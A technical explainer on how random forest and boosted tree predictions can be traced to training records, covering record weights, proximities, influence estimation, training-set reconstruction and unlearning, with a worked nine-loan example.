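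Boosted trees need a different calculation, because their leaves hold corrections. *Explaining the Success of Nearest Neighbor Methods in Prediction* (2025) extends Lin and Jeon's observation to a wider class of ensembles, including boosting. Each correction is an average of residuals, and each residual is a label minus an earlier average of labels, so the prediction is still a weighted sum of labels. In the boosted loan model after one tree, records 5 to 9, which share the applicant's leaf, have weights of 0.12, and records 1 to 4 have weights of 0.10. The four repaid loans are all in that leaf, so they give 4 × 0.12 = 0.48, which matches the model's prediction of 0.480. Later trees can push some weights below zero, so the weights can't be read as shares of the prediction. With log loss, which most boosted classifiers use, the corrections are no longer linear in the labels, so this weighted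 sum doesn't apply.

### How many records a prediction draws on

Nine loans fit in a table, but a real forest may draw on thousands of records. In *Example-Based Explanations of Random Forest Predictions*, Boström (2023) counted the records with non-zero weight. Boström modified scikit-learn to track the in-bag counts and checked that the weighted sums reproduced the library's predictions.

The first experiments used 4,200 chemical compounds, described by yes/no features that encode their molecular structure. The task was to predict how much more readily a compound dissolves in an oily solvent than in water, first as a number and then as one of two classes (above or below the average). Boström trained on nine tenths of the compounds and tested on the rest, repeating this ten times. The base settings were 100 trees and a minimum leaf size of 1, and Boström varied one setting at a time.

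| Setting | Records per prediction, regression | Error (RMSE) | Records per prediction, two classes | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 trees | 53.6 | 0.852 | 566.3 | 0.789 |
| 500 trees | 167.4 | 0.846 | 1,382.4 | 0.788 |
| 1,500 trees | 322.5 | 0.844 | 2,050.3 | 0.791 |
| Minimum leaf size 1 | 53.5 | 0.849 | 567.6 | 0.789 |
| Minimum leaf size 5 | 267.2 | 0.872 | 702.3 | 0.766 |
| Minimum leaf size 30 | 978.3 | 0.992 | 2,668.6 | 0.710 |

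Predictions from forests with more trees use more training records, but the number grows less than proportionally because trees often share records. With 100 regression trees whose leaves mostly hold one record each, a prediction could use about 100 different records but used 54 on average. Beyond 500 trees, the number of records kept rising while the error barely changed. Larger leaves increased both the number of records and the error.

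A two-class prediction draws on about ten times as many training records as a regression prediction. A regression tree keeps splitting until the labels in a leaf are nearly identical, but a two-class tree can stop as soon as a leaf is pure, even if the leaf is large. When the training set grew from 500 to 3,500 compounds, the number of records per prediction fell from 61.7 to 54.1 in regression but rose from 306.8 to 560.5 with two classes. Boström's advice to use as much data as possible, on the grounds that both accuracy and brevity can benefit, therefore suits regression better.

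### Keeping only the heaviest records

Boström shortens long lists by keeping only the k records with the largest weights, rescaling those weights to sum to 1, and predicting from them. On the compounds, with 8,192 features and 500 trees, the full forest used 137.5 records per prediction and had an error of 0.796. The top 15 records gave the same error, and the top 20 gave 0.793. The error rose to 0.822 with five records and 0.988 with one.

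The second data set was MNIST, which has 70,000 images of handwritten digits. A 500-tree forest drew on an average of 5,846.9 training images per prediction, nearly as many as the training data contain for any one digit. Its accuracy was 0.972, compared with 0.974 when using only the top 10 images for each prediction and 0.984 when using the top 100.

Boström calls the short lists exact explanations. They are exact for the new procedure, because no other record enters its prediction, but they can be very incomplete as explanations of the original forest. The top 10 MNIST images carry 4.8% of the original weight on average, while the top 15 compounds carry 64%.

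In the loan example, the three heaviest records, 1, 6 and 3, hold half the weight, and all three loans went unpaid. A forest restricted to these records would give the applicant a 0 instead of 1/3. The decision would be the same, but the list would no longer reflect the tree that predicted repayment. A lender that wants to keep the original forest should show the top records with their unscaled weights and state how much weight the other records hold.

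Koster and Krüger (2024), in *Simplifying Random Forests' Probabilistic Forecasts*, tested the same idea on 18 regression data sets with forests of 1,000 trees. They scored the whole predicted distribution and the average separately. These are the median changes in error compared with the full forest:

| Records kept | Distribution | Average |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 25% worse | 22% worse |
| 5 | 14% worse | 12% worse |
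| 10 | 5% worse | 2% worse |
| 20 | equal | 2% better |
| 50 | 2% better | 5% better |

Dropping the training records with small weights can improve a forecast. Koster and Krüger's explanation is that a forest estimates its large weights fairly precisely and its many small ones with a lot of noise, so dropping the small ones can remove more noise than information. When the features are weak predictors of the outcome, dropping records makes the forecast worse. On data about transport delays in Zurich, the three heaviest records held 1.5% of the weight on average, and keeping only those made the forecast 33% worse. The best forecast there is close to an average over all the training records, which a few records can't approximate.

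The paper's worked example uses a German household survey to forecast the 2019 salary of a 47-year-old man who lives alone and works in finance. The forest gave weight to 171 earlier records and predicted €84,705. The five records with the most weight held 47% of the total and on their own predicted €84,184. The man actually earned €83,279. A reader can take in the five records at a glance. All describe men in the same industry who live alone, with salaries from €51,608 to €100,433, and three are the man's own answers from earlier years. This makes the forecast easy to believe. It also shows that the forest relies largely on the man's own past records, which a list of feature importances would not reveal.

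### Proximity

Record weights compare a new record with the training data. Many uses of forests need a similarity between any two records, and the usual measure is *proximity*. Breiman defined it as the share of trees in which records i and j land in the same leaf:

$$p_{\text{original}}(i,j) = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{t=1}^{B} \mathbf 1[\,i \text{ and } j \text{ share a leaf in tree } t\,]$$

The applicant's proximity is 2/3 to records 1, 2, 4, 5 and 6, and 1/3 to the others. These proximities differ from the record weights because they don't account for leaf size and they include out-of-bag records. Using them as weights, scaled to sum to 1, gives a prediction of 5/14 (0.357) for the applicant, whereas the forest predicts 1/3.

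The discrepancy is mild for a new record but serious between training records. If a tree is grown until its leaves are pure, two in-bag records with different labels always end up in different leaves, however alike they are otherwise. Any two training records are both in-bag in about 40% of bootstrap trees (0.63 × 0.63). The proximities therefore exaggerate the separation between classes, and so do maps drawn from them.

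Record 5, a repaid loan, shows the effect. It is in-bag for trees 1 and 2, where it shares its leaf only with other repaid loans. It is out-of-bag for tree 3, where it lands among the unpaid ones. Its original proximity is 2/3 to each of the other repaid loans and 1/3 to each unpaid loan. A prediction weighted by those proximities gives 6/11, so record 5 looks like an ordinary repaid loan, even though the only tree trained without it misclassified it.

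One attempted fix, *out-of-bag proximity*, considers only the trees for which both records are out-of-bag and measures the share in which they land in the same leaf. This avoids the forced separation but ignores the in-bag records, which determine the forest's predictions. For the applicant, it is defined only with records 2, 4, 5 and 8, because the others are in-bag for every tree. Records 2, 4 and 5 share the applicant's leaf in tree 3, and their average label is 1/3. This matches the forest's output only by coincidence, since tree 3's prediction comes from records 1, 3 and 6.

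Rhodes and colleagues proposed a third definition, RF-GAP (random forest geometry- and accuracy-preserving proximity). For record i it uses only the set $O_i$ of trees for which i is out-of-bag, and in each of them it compares i with the in-bag records in its leaf, of which there are $n_t(i)$ counting repeats. Li, Rosaler and colleagues (2024), in *Quantile Regression using Random Forest Proximities*, write out the repeated draws explicitly:

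$$p_{\text{GAP}}(i,j) = \sum_{t \in O_i} \frac{c_{j,t}(i)}{n_t(i)\,|O_i|}$$

RF-GAP is the same record weight, computed only over trees that were not trained on record i. A new record is out-of-bag for every tree, so RF-GAP gives the applicant the same weights as before, 7/36, 1/9 and 1/12. For record 5 it gives 1/3 to each of records 1, 3 and 6 and 0 to the repaid loans, so the predicted value is 0, which is the same mistake the forest makes in its out-of-bag prediction.

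Rhodes and colleagues proved that, for regression, the RF-GAP-weighted average of the labels equals the forest's out-of-bag prediction. For classification, they proved that the RF-GAP-weighted vote equals the forest's out-of-bag vote, assuming pure leaves. Unlike the original measure, RF-GAP is not symmetric, because the proximity of i to j depends on the trees that left out i, while the proximity of j to i depends on the trees that left out j.

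Rhodes and colleagues compared the definitions on 19 public data sets by using each one to weight predictions. On diabetes data, the forest's out-of-bag error was 24.3%. The error from the original proximity differed from that figure by 14.8 percentage points, the out-of-bag version by 2.8 and RF-GAP by 0.2, which was due to random tie-breaking. On new patients, the gaps were only 0.6, 1.3 and 0 points. The original proximity therefore describes the forest's predictions poorly on training data but tolerably on new data. They also deleted values at random from 16 data sets and filled them in with proximity-weighted averages. RF-GAP gave the most accurate values on every data set when half the values or fewer were missing.

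Different weights on the training records can give the same prediction. For example, putting 1/3 on record 5 and 2/3 on record 1 gives the applicant 1/3, as the RF-GAP weights do. Li and colleagues describe the RF-GAP values as the only weights that exactly recover the forest's predictions, but this is true only if the weights must reproduce the forest's prediction for any labels the records might have had, with the leaves held fixed. So a matching total is weak evidence that a list of records explains a prediction, and a user should ask whether the weights come from the leaves.

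### Typical records

Proximity can also summarise a whole class by a few *prototypes*, real records that each represent many others. Breiman's prototype for a class is the record with the most members of its own class among its k nearest neighbours by proximity. In the loan forest, records 1, 2 and 4 land together in every tree, as do records 7, 8 and 9, so one loan from each group can represent the rest. Records 3, 5 and 6 fit neither group perfectly, and a summary with one prototype per class would not show them.

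*Tree Space Prototypes* (Tan, Hooker and Wells, 2016) added the requirement that a prototype be far from the other classes. Its method also keeps dividing a class and adding prototypes until every record is close enough to one. The prototypes were tested by giving each new record the class of its nearest prototype. On iris flowers, six prototypes classified 93% correctly and a rival method with 26 classified 97%, a difference of one flower in a test set of 30. On diabetes data, two prototypes reached 72%. The rival reached 76%, but it used all 461 training records as prototypes, so it did not summarise the data. Always answering "no diabetes" would be right for about 65% of the patients in that data set.

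The method did badly at classifying six types of glass fragment. Its best result was 47%, with 18 prototypes, while the rival method reached 70% by using 119 of the 128 training records. Some classes may have no small set of typical members, and a short list of prototypes is misleading for those classes.

These scores measure how much information the prototypes hold about the classes, not whether people who see them understand the forest better or spot its mistakes more often. Tan and colleagues planned in 2016 to ask experts whether the prototypes were good, and Boström left the usefulness of weighted examples in practical tasks to later research. Koster and Krüger argue that people can handle a handful of scenarios, citing a survey that asks business executives about future sales in that form. That evidence is indirect, but it makes it reasonable to guess that people can use a list of five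 past salaries.

Examples also help only when a person can judge them. Boström illustrates the method with drawings of molecules, which a chemist can compare by eye, and images of digits, which anyone can. The shortened forest misclassified one 7 as a 2, and a user can look at the five training images the prediction was based on and decide whether to trust it. A user could not make the same check with rows of 8,192 yes/no features.

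### What a published forest gives away

Tracing a prediction to past records means somebody sees those records. A lender that showed the applicant records 1 and 6 would disclose two other people's finances. Even if the lender published only the forest, without the data, the trees could reveal most of the records.

*Trained Random Forests Completely Reveal your Dataset* (Ferry, Fukasawa and colleagues, 2024) rebuilt training sets from scikit-learn forests trained on Florida criminal records, US census data and data on credit-card clients. When the forest used no bootstrap and its trees had no depth limit, the method recovered every value of every record, given enough trees. With the bootstrap, it recovered about 90 to 95% of the data. Most of the difference comes from uncertainty about how often each tree used each record, so the bootstrap gives the records some protection by itself.

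Ferry and colleagues rebuilt the records from the complete trees, including the number of training records of each class at every node, which scikit-learn stores by default. They also knew how many training records there were and what values each feature could take. They had converted the data to between 15 and 22 yes/no features, and most experiments used training sets of 100 records. The recovery rate is the share of yes/no values that match after each rebuilt record is paired with a real one, and random guessing would also get many of those right. On the credit-card data, with the bootstrap, 100 trees and no depth limit, the search found no solution within its five-hour limit in four of five runs, and the averages exclude those runs.

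The small training sets offer only limited reassurance, because Ferry and colleagues rebuilt 1,500 criminal records almost perfectly, in about two hours on average, from forests trained without the bootstrap. Forests that predicted poorly revealed as much about their training records as forests that predicted well. Deeper trees and more trees both made recovery easier. Privacy therefore conflicts with short explanations, because the fully grown trees that kept Boström's lists of records short also reveal the most.

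The standard defence is *differential privacy*, which adds calibrated noise during training so that no single record can noticeably change the published model. *Training Set Reconstruction from Differentially Private Forests* (Gorgé, Ferry and colleagues, 2025) found that forests with meaningful differential privacy guarantees can still leak substantial parts of their training data. The only forests that fully resisted reconstruction predicted no better than a constant answer. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* notes that the danger grows if an organisation releases several models trained on the same records. Removing the class counts from the nodes before publishing a forest would be a simpler precaution, but Ferry and colleagues left that case to future work, so their results do not show how much protection it would give.

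## What changes when a training record is removed

Record weights describe an existing forest. A lender who suspects that an old entry is wrong may instead want to know what the forest would have predicted without it. The question "which record drove this prediction?" can therefore refer to a record's share of the prediction, the effect of deleting the record while keeping the splits, or the effect of deleting it and growing the trees again. The three answers differ for record 5 of the loan example (income 35, debt 30, repaid).

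### Three answers for one loan

Record 5 has a record weight of 1/12 in the prediction, all of it from tree 1, where it shares the applicant's leaf with records 7, 8 and 9.

If the lender removes record 5 and keeps every split, the forest still predicts 1/3. The leaf in tree 1 still holds records 7, 8 and 9, which all repaid, so tree 1 still predicts 1. The prediction would fall by 1/12 if record 5 stayed in the data but its label changed to defaulted. With the same splits, the leaf would then average 3/4 and the forest would predict 1/4.

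Growing the trees again gives a different result, even with the same random draws. Without record 5, tree 1's old root split leaves records 6 to 9 on the right, three repaid and one unpaid. That node has an impurity of 2 × 3/4 × 1/4 = 0.375, so the split scores 4/8 × 0.375 = 0.188. A split on income at 52.5 now scores 0, because everyone below it defaulted and everyone above it repaid. Record 5 was the only low-income borrower who repaid, and it alone had kept that split from scoring 0. The new tree 1 sends the applicant, whose income is 45, to the left and predicts 0. Tree 2 still splits on debt at 45 and tree 3 never used record 5, so the forest predicts (0 + 0 + 0)/3 = 0.

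| What happens to record 5 | Tree 1 | Tree 2 | Tree 3 | Forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 |
| Label changes to 0, splits kept | 3/4 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 |
| Deleted, splits kept | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 |
| Deleted, trees regrown | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The weights do not show which records would change the prediction if removed. Records 8 and 9 have the same weight as record 5, but removing either one and regrowing the forest leaves the prediction at 1/3. Record 6 describes a borrower who defaulted, and regrowing the forest without it raises the prediction to 2/3, which reverses the decision. The prediction rises because tree 3's threshold drops from 52.5 to 40, which puts the applicant on the same side as the borrowers who repaid.

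### Retraining without each record in turn

The *influence* of a record is the change in a prediction when someone removes the record and fits the model again:

$$\text{influence}_i(x) = \hat y_{-i}(x) - \hat y(x)$$

Here $\hat y_{-i}$ is the model trained without record i. Record 5 has an influence of 0 − 1/3 = −1/3 on the applicant's prediction. Repeating this calculation for every training record is called *leave-one-out retraining*. It works for any model and needs no approximation, but it requires one retraining per record.

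Much of the literature measures how removing a training record changes the model's error on a given record, rather than its prediction. *Adapting and Evaluating Influence-Estimation Methods for Gradient-Boosted Decision Trees* (Brophy, Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022) does this, and counts a training record as helpful if removing it increases the error. Measuring the error requires a known outcome, and the applicant's outcome is not known yet.

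Two forests grown on identical data with different random draws give slightly different predictions, so retraining once without a record mixes the effect of removing it with the effect of the new draws. To separate them, the analyst has to keep the draws fixed or average over many retrainings.

A bootstrap forest lets us estimate the effect of removing a record with little computation. Averaging only the trees for which the record is out-of-bag approximates a smaller forest grown without it. In the loan example, only tree 3 left out record 5, and it predicts 0, which happens to match the regrown forest. With 500 trees, the estimate would use about 184 of them. *SubSample*, which Brophy and colleagues include in their comparison, applies the same idea to any model. It trains 4,000 models on random 70% samples and compares those trained with the record to those trained without it.

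### Shortcuts for boosted trees

A boosted model has no such spare trees, because each tree depends on all the trees before it. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to estimate a record's influence from a single trained model. The four best-known methods (LeafRefit, LeafInfluence, BoostIn and TREX) all keep the splits fixed.

Adding a second tree to the boosted loan model shows the differences. After the first tree, which splits on income at 32.5, the applicant's prediction is 0.480. The best single split of the new residuals is on debt at 45, which groups the applicant with records 1, 2, 4 and 6. Their average residual is −0.42, so with a learning rate of 0.1 the prediction becomes 0.480 − 0.042 = 0.438.

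*Finding Influential Training Samples for Gradient Boosted Decision Trees* (Sharchilev, Ustinovsky and colleagues, 2018) introduces *LeafRefit*, which removes the record from its leaf in the first tree and recomputes the leaf's value. This changes the running prediction, and therefore the residual, of every record in that leaf. The method then recomputes the next tree's leaf values from the new residuals, and so on to the last tree.

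Removing record 5 lowers the starting average from 4/9 to 3/8. The applicant's first leaf now holds records 6 to 9, with an average residual of 0.375, which brings the running prediction to 0.4125. The second leaf's average residual is −0.356, so LeafRefit's final prediction is 0.377. Retraining gives 0.304, because both trees would then split on income at 52.5. The fall LeafRefit predicts is a little under half of the true fall.

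*LeafInfluence*, from the same paper, measures how fast the prediction changes as the record's weight rises slightly above one. A small enough change in weight cannot alter a split, so the fixed structure is no longer an assumption. For squared error, the leaf's value changes at a rate equal to the record's residual minus the leaf's average residual, divided by the number of records in the leaf. Record 5 has a residual of 0.556 in a leaf of five records whose average is 0.356, so the rate is 0.04, or 0.004 after multiplying by the learning rate.

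The method also follows the knock-on effects. Raising the first leaf's value raises the running prediction for record 6. This lowers the record's residual, which in turn lowers the value of the applicant's second leaf. In this small model the effect is only −0.0001, but with hundreds of trees every change can spread to almost every record, and following all these changes makes the method very slow.

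*BoostIn*, which Brophy and colleagues introduced, ignores the knock-on effects. In each tree where the training record and the target record share a leaf, it estimates how the training record shifted that leaf's value. It multiplies each shift by how steeply the target's error was changing at that stage of training, then adds up the results. Record 5's score comes only from the first tree, because the applicant's second leaf does not contain it.

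*TREX* replaces the boosted model with a simpler one that it can take apart. Brophy and Lowd (2020), in *TREX*, describe each record by the leaves it reaches and fit a weighted similarity model to the boosted model's own predictions. The new model's score for a record is

$$f(x) = \sum_i \alpha_i\, \hat y_i\, k(x, x_i)$$

where $k$ measures how similarly the trees treat two records, $\hat y_i$ is the boosted model's predicted class for training record i (−1 or +1), and $\alpha_i$ is a learned weight. Each term of the sum is one record's contribution. These contributions describe the substitute model exactly and the boosted model only as well as the substitute imitates it.

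Brophy and Lowd planted an error in US census data to show what such a list can reveal. They kept 98 of the 395 people under 18 and relabelled 83 of them as earning over $50,000 a year. The model then made the same mistake about 17-year-olds in the test data. For one of these errors, TREX's plot of similarities showed a cluster of very similar training records that pushed strongly towards the wrong answer. The cluster contained 97 of the 98 teenagers. This was an easy case, since the bad records were nearly alike and all wrong in the same way.

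Brophy and colleagues timed the methods on 13 smaller data sets. The table shows how many seconds each method took to score every training record for one prediction on three of those data sets.

| Method | Splits | German credit (1,000 records) | Spam e-mail (4,601) | Dry beans (13,611) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoostIn | fixed | 0.03 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| TREX | fixed | 0.4 | 1.2 | 4.0 |
| Leave-one-out | regrown | 21 | 3,064 | 4,194 |
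| SubSample | regrown | 101 | 2,724 | 1,414 |
| LeafInfluence | fixed | 48 | 6,313 | 70,618 |
| LeafRefit | fixed | 70 | 7,935 | 132,503 |

LeafRefit and LeafInfluence were slower than the retraining they were meant to avoid. On the beans, LeafRefit took about 37 hours.

### Exact weights for boosted trees

In *AXIL* (2023, revised April 2026), Geertsema and Lu compute the exact weight of each training label in the prediction of a boosted model fitted with squared error, rather than estimating the effect of deleting records.

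Let $K_t$ be a table whose row i holds the weights behind record i's prediction after t trees. The model starts from the average label, so every entry of $K_0$ is 1/N. Each new tree then updates the table:

$$K_t = K_{t-1} + \lambda W_t (I - K_{t-1})$$

The matrix $I - K_{t-1}$ turns labels into residuals, $W_t$ averages those residuals within the leaves of tree t, and λ is the learning rate. After one tree, the recursion gives the boosted loan model's earlier weights of 0.12 and 0.10.

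The full table has N² entries, which for a million records would take 8 terabytes. To explain one prediction, AXIL needs only one row, and it gets it by going through the trees backwards. For a new record, let $c_t$ hold 1/(leaf size) for each training record in the new record's leaf in tree t, and 0 for the rest. Then

$$p_{T+1} = 0, \qquad p_t = \lambda c_t + p_{t+1} - \lambda W_t\, p_{t+1}, \qquad k_j = p_{1,j} + \frac{1 - \sum_i p_{1,i}}{N}$$

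and $k_j$ is the weight of training record j.

In the loan model, the pass begins with the debt tree, which gives 0.1 × 1/4 = 0.025 to each of records 1, 2, 4 and 6. These credits apply to residuals that the income tree helped to set. At the income tree, the pass therefore subtracts from each record's credit a tenth of the average credit in its leaf. It then adds the income tree's own contribution, 0.1 × 1/5 = 0.02, to each of records 5 to 9. The credits now total 0.19, and the starting average spreads the remaining 0.81 equally, adding 0.09 to each record.

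| Records | After the debt tree | After the income tree | Final weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 4 | 0.0250 | 0.0231 | 0.1131 each |
| 3 | 0 | −0.0019 | 0.0881 |
| 5, 7, 8, 9 | 0 | 0.0195 | 0.1095 each |
| 6 | 0.0250 | 0.0445 | 0.1345 |

The four repaid loans have a total weight of 4 × 0.1095 = 0.438, which is the model's prediction. Record 6 has the largest weight because it shares the applicant's leaf in both trees. The time needed to compute the weights grows in proportion to the number of records. With 100 trees and a million records, Geertsema and Lu computed the weights for ten predictions in 11.8 seconds.

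An AXIL weight is the change in the prediction when one training label rises by one unit and the splits stay fixed. If record 5 had defaulted, the prediction would fall by 0.1095, to 0.329. Deleting the record instead gives 0.377 if the leaves are refitted and 0.304 if the trees are grown again. Geertsema and Lu say that the weights do not measure the effect of removal.

When the splits are fixed, the weights do not depend on the labels. A record with a large weight can therefore be removed without changing the prediction if the other records in its leaf have the same label. The weights also cannot rank records by their total importance, because each record's weights add up to 1 across the training predictions when every tree uses all the data.

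For boosted classifiers that minimise log loss, the exact result fails before the first tree, because the model starts from the log-odds of the two classes. If the starting value for nine loans were a weighted sum of their labels, each loan would need the same weight c, because the starting value depends only on how many loans were repaid. With one loan repaid, the starting value is log(1/8) = −2.08, so c must be −2.08. With eight repaid, the weighted sum would be 8c = −16.6, but the starting value is log 8 = 2.08. Geertsema and Lu prove that this contradiction always arises with at least three records and both classes present, and only an exact cancellation by later trees could remove it.

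The result also fails with absolute-error and quantile losses, and with L1 regularisation, which sets small leaf values to zero. For models without exact weights, Geertsema and Lu propose approximating the weights by the rate at which predictions respond to small label changes, but they leave open how good the approximation is.

### Testing the methods by retraining

Brophy and colleagues ran the broadest comparison, with eight methods on 22 data sets and four boosting libraries. Each method ranked the training records by how much they helped the model predict a given test record. The researchers removed the top 0.1% to 2%, retrained the model, and measured how much the error on that test record grew. They repeated this for 100 test records per data set. Four more tests changed labels instead of deleting records, or scored the training records against a group of test records.

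On the 13 smaller data sets, LeafRefit ranked highest for explaining a single prediction, followed by BoostIn and LeafInfluence, which did about equally well. For groups of test records, BoostIn was best or joint best. BoostIn also found slightly more mislabelled records than the far simpler method of checking the records with the largest errors first.

Surprisingly, leave-one-out retraining did only marginally better than removing records at random. To find out why, Brophy and colleagues removed records one at a time. Leave-one-out correctly picked the most influential record, and removing it raised the error more than removing any other method's first choice. But removing the two records it ranked highest had less effect on average than removing the top one alone.

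The loan example shows how this can happen. Deleting record 5 lowers the forest's prediction from 1/3 to 0, and deleting record 6 raises it to 2/3. With both deleted, tree 1 splits on income at 42.5 and tree 3 at 40, and the applicant falls on the repaid side of each. The prediction is again 2/3, so deleting record 5 has no effect once record 6 is gone. Record 5's effect depended on tree 1 having a perfect split at 52.5, and that threshold depended on record 6.

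Recomputing the influences after every deletion helped all the methods, but leave-one-out still levelled off, and LeafRefit and BoostIn overtook it. Brophy and colleagues conclude that estimates with fixed splits find influential groups better because they ignore the erratic effects of changed splits. That seems right, because when several records shift a leaf's average in the same direction, their effects add up, whereas one deletion may change a split and the next may change it back.

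The same estimates can be badly wrong about one record. Sharchilev and colleagues sampled 2,000 census training records whose removal changed the structure of the trees and 2,000 whose removal did not. They scored how closely LeafRefit's ranking matched true leave-one-out retraining, with 1 as a perfect match. LeafRefit scored 1.00 where the structure stayed the same and 0.10 where it changed. LeafInfluence scored 1.00 in both groups, but it was scored against the effect of a tiny change in a record's weight, not the effect of deleting the record.

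A fixed-split score is a reasonable way to choose a batch of records to inspect, but a poor basis for telling someone whether deleting their record would have changed a decision.

AXIL appeared after this comparison. In the first of their two tests of AXIL, Geertsema and Lu changed training labels while keeping the splits fixed, then checked how well each method's scores matched the change in predictions. AXIL's correlation was 1.000 on all 20 regression data sets, while TREX averaged about 0.67 and BoostIn about 0.28. AXIL was bound to score highest because it calculates the quantity being predicted, but the result still shows that the methods' scores are not interchangeable.

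Their harder test adapted the removal experiment. For up to 100 test records per data set, they removed the 0.1% to 2% of training records with the largest absolute scores and retrained the model. The faithfulness score was the average absolute change in the prediction, so a higher faithfulness score means the method found more influential training records.

AXIL had the highest average score on 14 of the 20 data sets and was statistically tied for best on four others. BoostIn beat it on the remaining two. Many of AXIL's 14 leads were small, and it was the only method in the top group on only five data sets. BoostIn was best or tied on 11 and TREX on nine. The widest margin was on the Titanic passenger data, where AXIL scored 13.99 and the runner-up, TREX, scored 9.75. On the white wine data, TREX scored 0.241 and AXIL 0.239. AXIL was also the fastest method on every data set, so it is a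 sensible choice for boosted regression even when its lead in faithfulness is slight.

All of this evidence concerns boosted trees, in which a changed split in an early tree alters the residuals that every later tree is fitted to. A forest's trees are built independently, so a change in one does not affect the others, and averaging reduces its effect on the prediction. The effect of deleting a single record should therefore be less erratic in a large forest, but these experiments did not test that.

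### How often a deletion changes a split

Research on *machine unlearning*, which means removing a person's record from a trained model without retraining from scratch, gives indirect evidence about forests. Privacy laws such as the EU's GDPR have led companies to look for ways to do this. Refitting only the leaves of a tree does not fully remove a record, because the old splits can still contain information about it. The threshold of 32.5 in tree 1 is the midpoint between record 4's income of 30 and record 5's income of 35, so anyone who knows the threshold and one of the incomes can work out the other.

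*Machine Unlearning for Random Forests* (Brophy and Lowd, 2020) introduces DaRE (data removal-enabled) forests, which delete records exactly, meaning that the updated forest has the same probability distribution as one trained without the record. Each node stores the counts needed to score its candidate splits, and each leaf lists its training records. To delete a record, the algorithm follows its path down the tree, updating the counts and rescoring the candidate splits at each node. If another split now scores better, it regrows the tree from that node down. Otherwise it continues to the leaf and removes the record there.

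Deleting record 8 from tree 1 takes little computation. The root's split on income at 32.5 now scores 0.188 and the alternative at 52.5 scores 0.208, so the root stays the same. The split on debt below it is still perfect, and the applicant's leaf loses one record. Deleting record 5 takes more computation because the root changes and the whole tree has to be regrown.

On 13 real data sets and one synthetic one, DaRE typically deleted records 100 to 10,000 times faster than full retraining, with a loss of less than 1% in predictive performance. *An Introduction to Machine Unlearning* (2022) describes this speedup as the number of records DaRE can delete in the time one full retraining takes. DaRE could not be this fast if deletions often changed splits near the root, where regrowing takes longest.

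Removing one record from a node of n records can shift a split's Gini score only by an amount of order 1/n, so the best split changes only if another split's score was already that close. Such a close score is likely with only nine loans, as at tree 1's root, where the two best income splits scored 0.178 and 0.185. Near the leaves of a large tree, nodes hold few records, so splits can change easily, but only a small part of the tree then needs regrowing. A typical deletion in a forest should therefore have a small, local effect, with an occasional large one when two splits high in a tree were nearly tied.

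Brophy and Lowd designed DaRE to avoid regrowing, so an ordinary forest is less stable than DaRE's speed suggests. Some versions choose the top splits at random and regrow them only if a deletion leaves one side empty. Lower nodes consider only a sample of thresholds, often between 5 and 25 per feature. An ordinary forest considers every midpoint, so its best threshold has more competition from other thresholds that score nearly as well. Neither the speeds nor the accuracy figures directly measure how often a split changed.

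*DynFrs* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2024) makes deletion faster still by putting each training record in only a fraction q of the trees. A deletion then affects only those trees, and each of them holds only a fraction q of the data, so the expected retraining work falls by a factor of 1/q². With q = 0.1, retraining is expected to take a hundredth of the work, and accuracy was similar or better on many data sets.

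When a split does change, DynFrs marks the node and postpones rebuilding. When a later prediction reaches the node, DynFrs rebuilds only the path needed for that prediction. Wang and colleagues report deletions between 4,000 and 1.5 million times faster than simple retraining. That speedup partly reflects the postponed rebuilding, so it is a weaker indication than DaRE's of how often splits change.

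Fast exact deletion also makes it feasible to compute leave-one-out influence for forests. An analyst could delete one record, note the new prediction, restore the forest and repeat this for the next record. At DaRE's speeds, doing this for 10,000 records would take about as long as 1 to 100 full retrainings instead of 10,000. The forest has to store the extra counts from the start, so the method does not work on a standard forest that is already trained.

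## Dividing a prediction among splits and features

Record weights and influence trace the applicant's prediction of 1/3 to past loans. A borrower is more likely to ask how much of the prediction comes from an income of 45 and how much from a debt of 50. That question has more than one defensible answer. For this applicant, income lowers the prediction under one common method and raises it under another, yet both sets of numbers add up to 1/3.

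### Importance over the whole forest

The oldest feature scores do not deal with single predictions. *Impurity importance*, also known as Gini importance or mean decrease in impurity, measures how much the splits on a feature helped to separate the training labels across all the trees. The gain from a split is the impurity of its node minus the weighted impurity of the two nodes below it. The score for feature j adds up the gains of every split on j, with each gain scaled by the node's share of the tree's records, and averages the total over the B trees:

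$$\text{Imp}(j) = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{t=1}^{B}\ \sum_{v \text{ splits on } j} \frac{n_v}{n_t}\,(H_v - G_v)$$

Here $n_v$ is the number of records at node v, $n_t$ is the number at the root of tree t, $H_v$ is the node's impurity and $G_v$ is the weighted score of its split.

In tree 1, the income split reduces the root's impurity from 0.494 to 0.178, a gain of 0.316. The debt split removes all of the 0.32 impurity in a node with five of the nine records, so its weighted gain is 5/9 × 0.32 = 0.178. In tree 2, the gains are 0.316 for debt and 0.178 for income. In tree 3, they are 0.48 for income and 0 for debt. Averaged over the three trees, the gain is 0.325 for income and 0.165 for debt, so income accounts for about two thirds of the total.

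The algorithm already computes these gains while growing the trees, so the score takes almost no extra computation, and most forest software reports it by default. But the score is biased. Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues (2007), in *Bias in random forest variable importance measures*, found that forest importance scores are unreliable when features differ in scale or number of categories. At each node the algorithm keeps the best split it finds, so a feature with many possible thresholds has more chances to appear useful by luck. In the loan data, income has eight possible thresholds at the root, whereas a yes/no feature such as "has a guarantor" would have one.

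Li and Melikechi (2026) proved in *Just add noise* that when no feature is related to the outcome, the probability that the root splits on a continuous feature rather than a categorical one approaches 1 as the data grow. Under the same condition, in trees of limited depth whose nodes each keep a fixed share of the data, the continuous features end up with all of the importance.

The bias remains even when the features matter. In one example, the outcome is the sum of a continuous feature, a yes/no feature and random noise, each with a variance of 1. The two features matter equally, but the scores settle at 2/3 for the continuous feature and 1/3 for the yes/no feature. A tree can split on the yes/no feature only once along any path. After that, a fully grown tree has to use the continuous feature to fit everything left, including the noise, and those splits add to the continuous feature's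 score.

Their remedy is to add a tiny random number to every categorical value, so that all features have the same number of possible thresholds. In the example, both scores then converge to 1/2. They simulated 200 records with 50 features, of which ten mattered, and measured the chance that a useful feature outranked a useless one. With independent features and a linear outcome, adding the random numbers raised this chance from 0.80 to 0.94, compared with 0.92 for two established corrections. Prediction error on 51 real data sets hardly changed. The remedy makes the ranking fairer, but a useless feature still gets a positive score, because the remedy spreads the credit for noise among the features instead of removing it.

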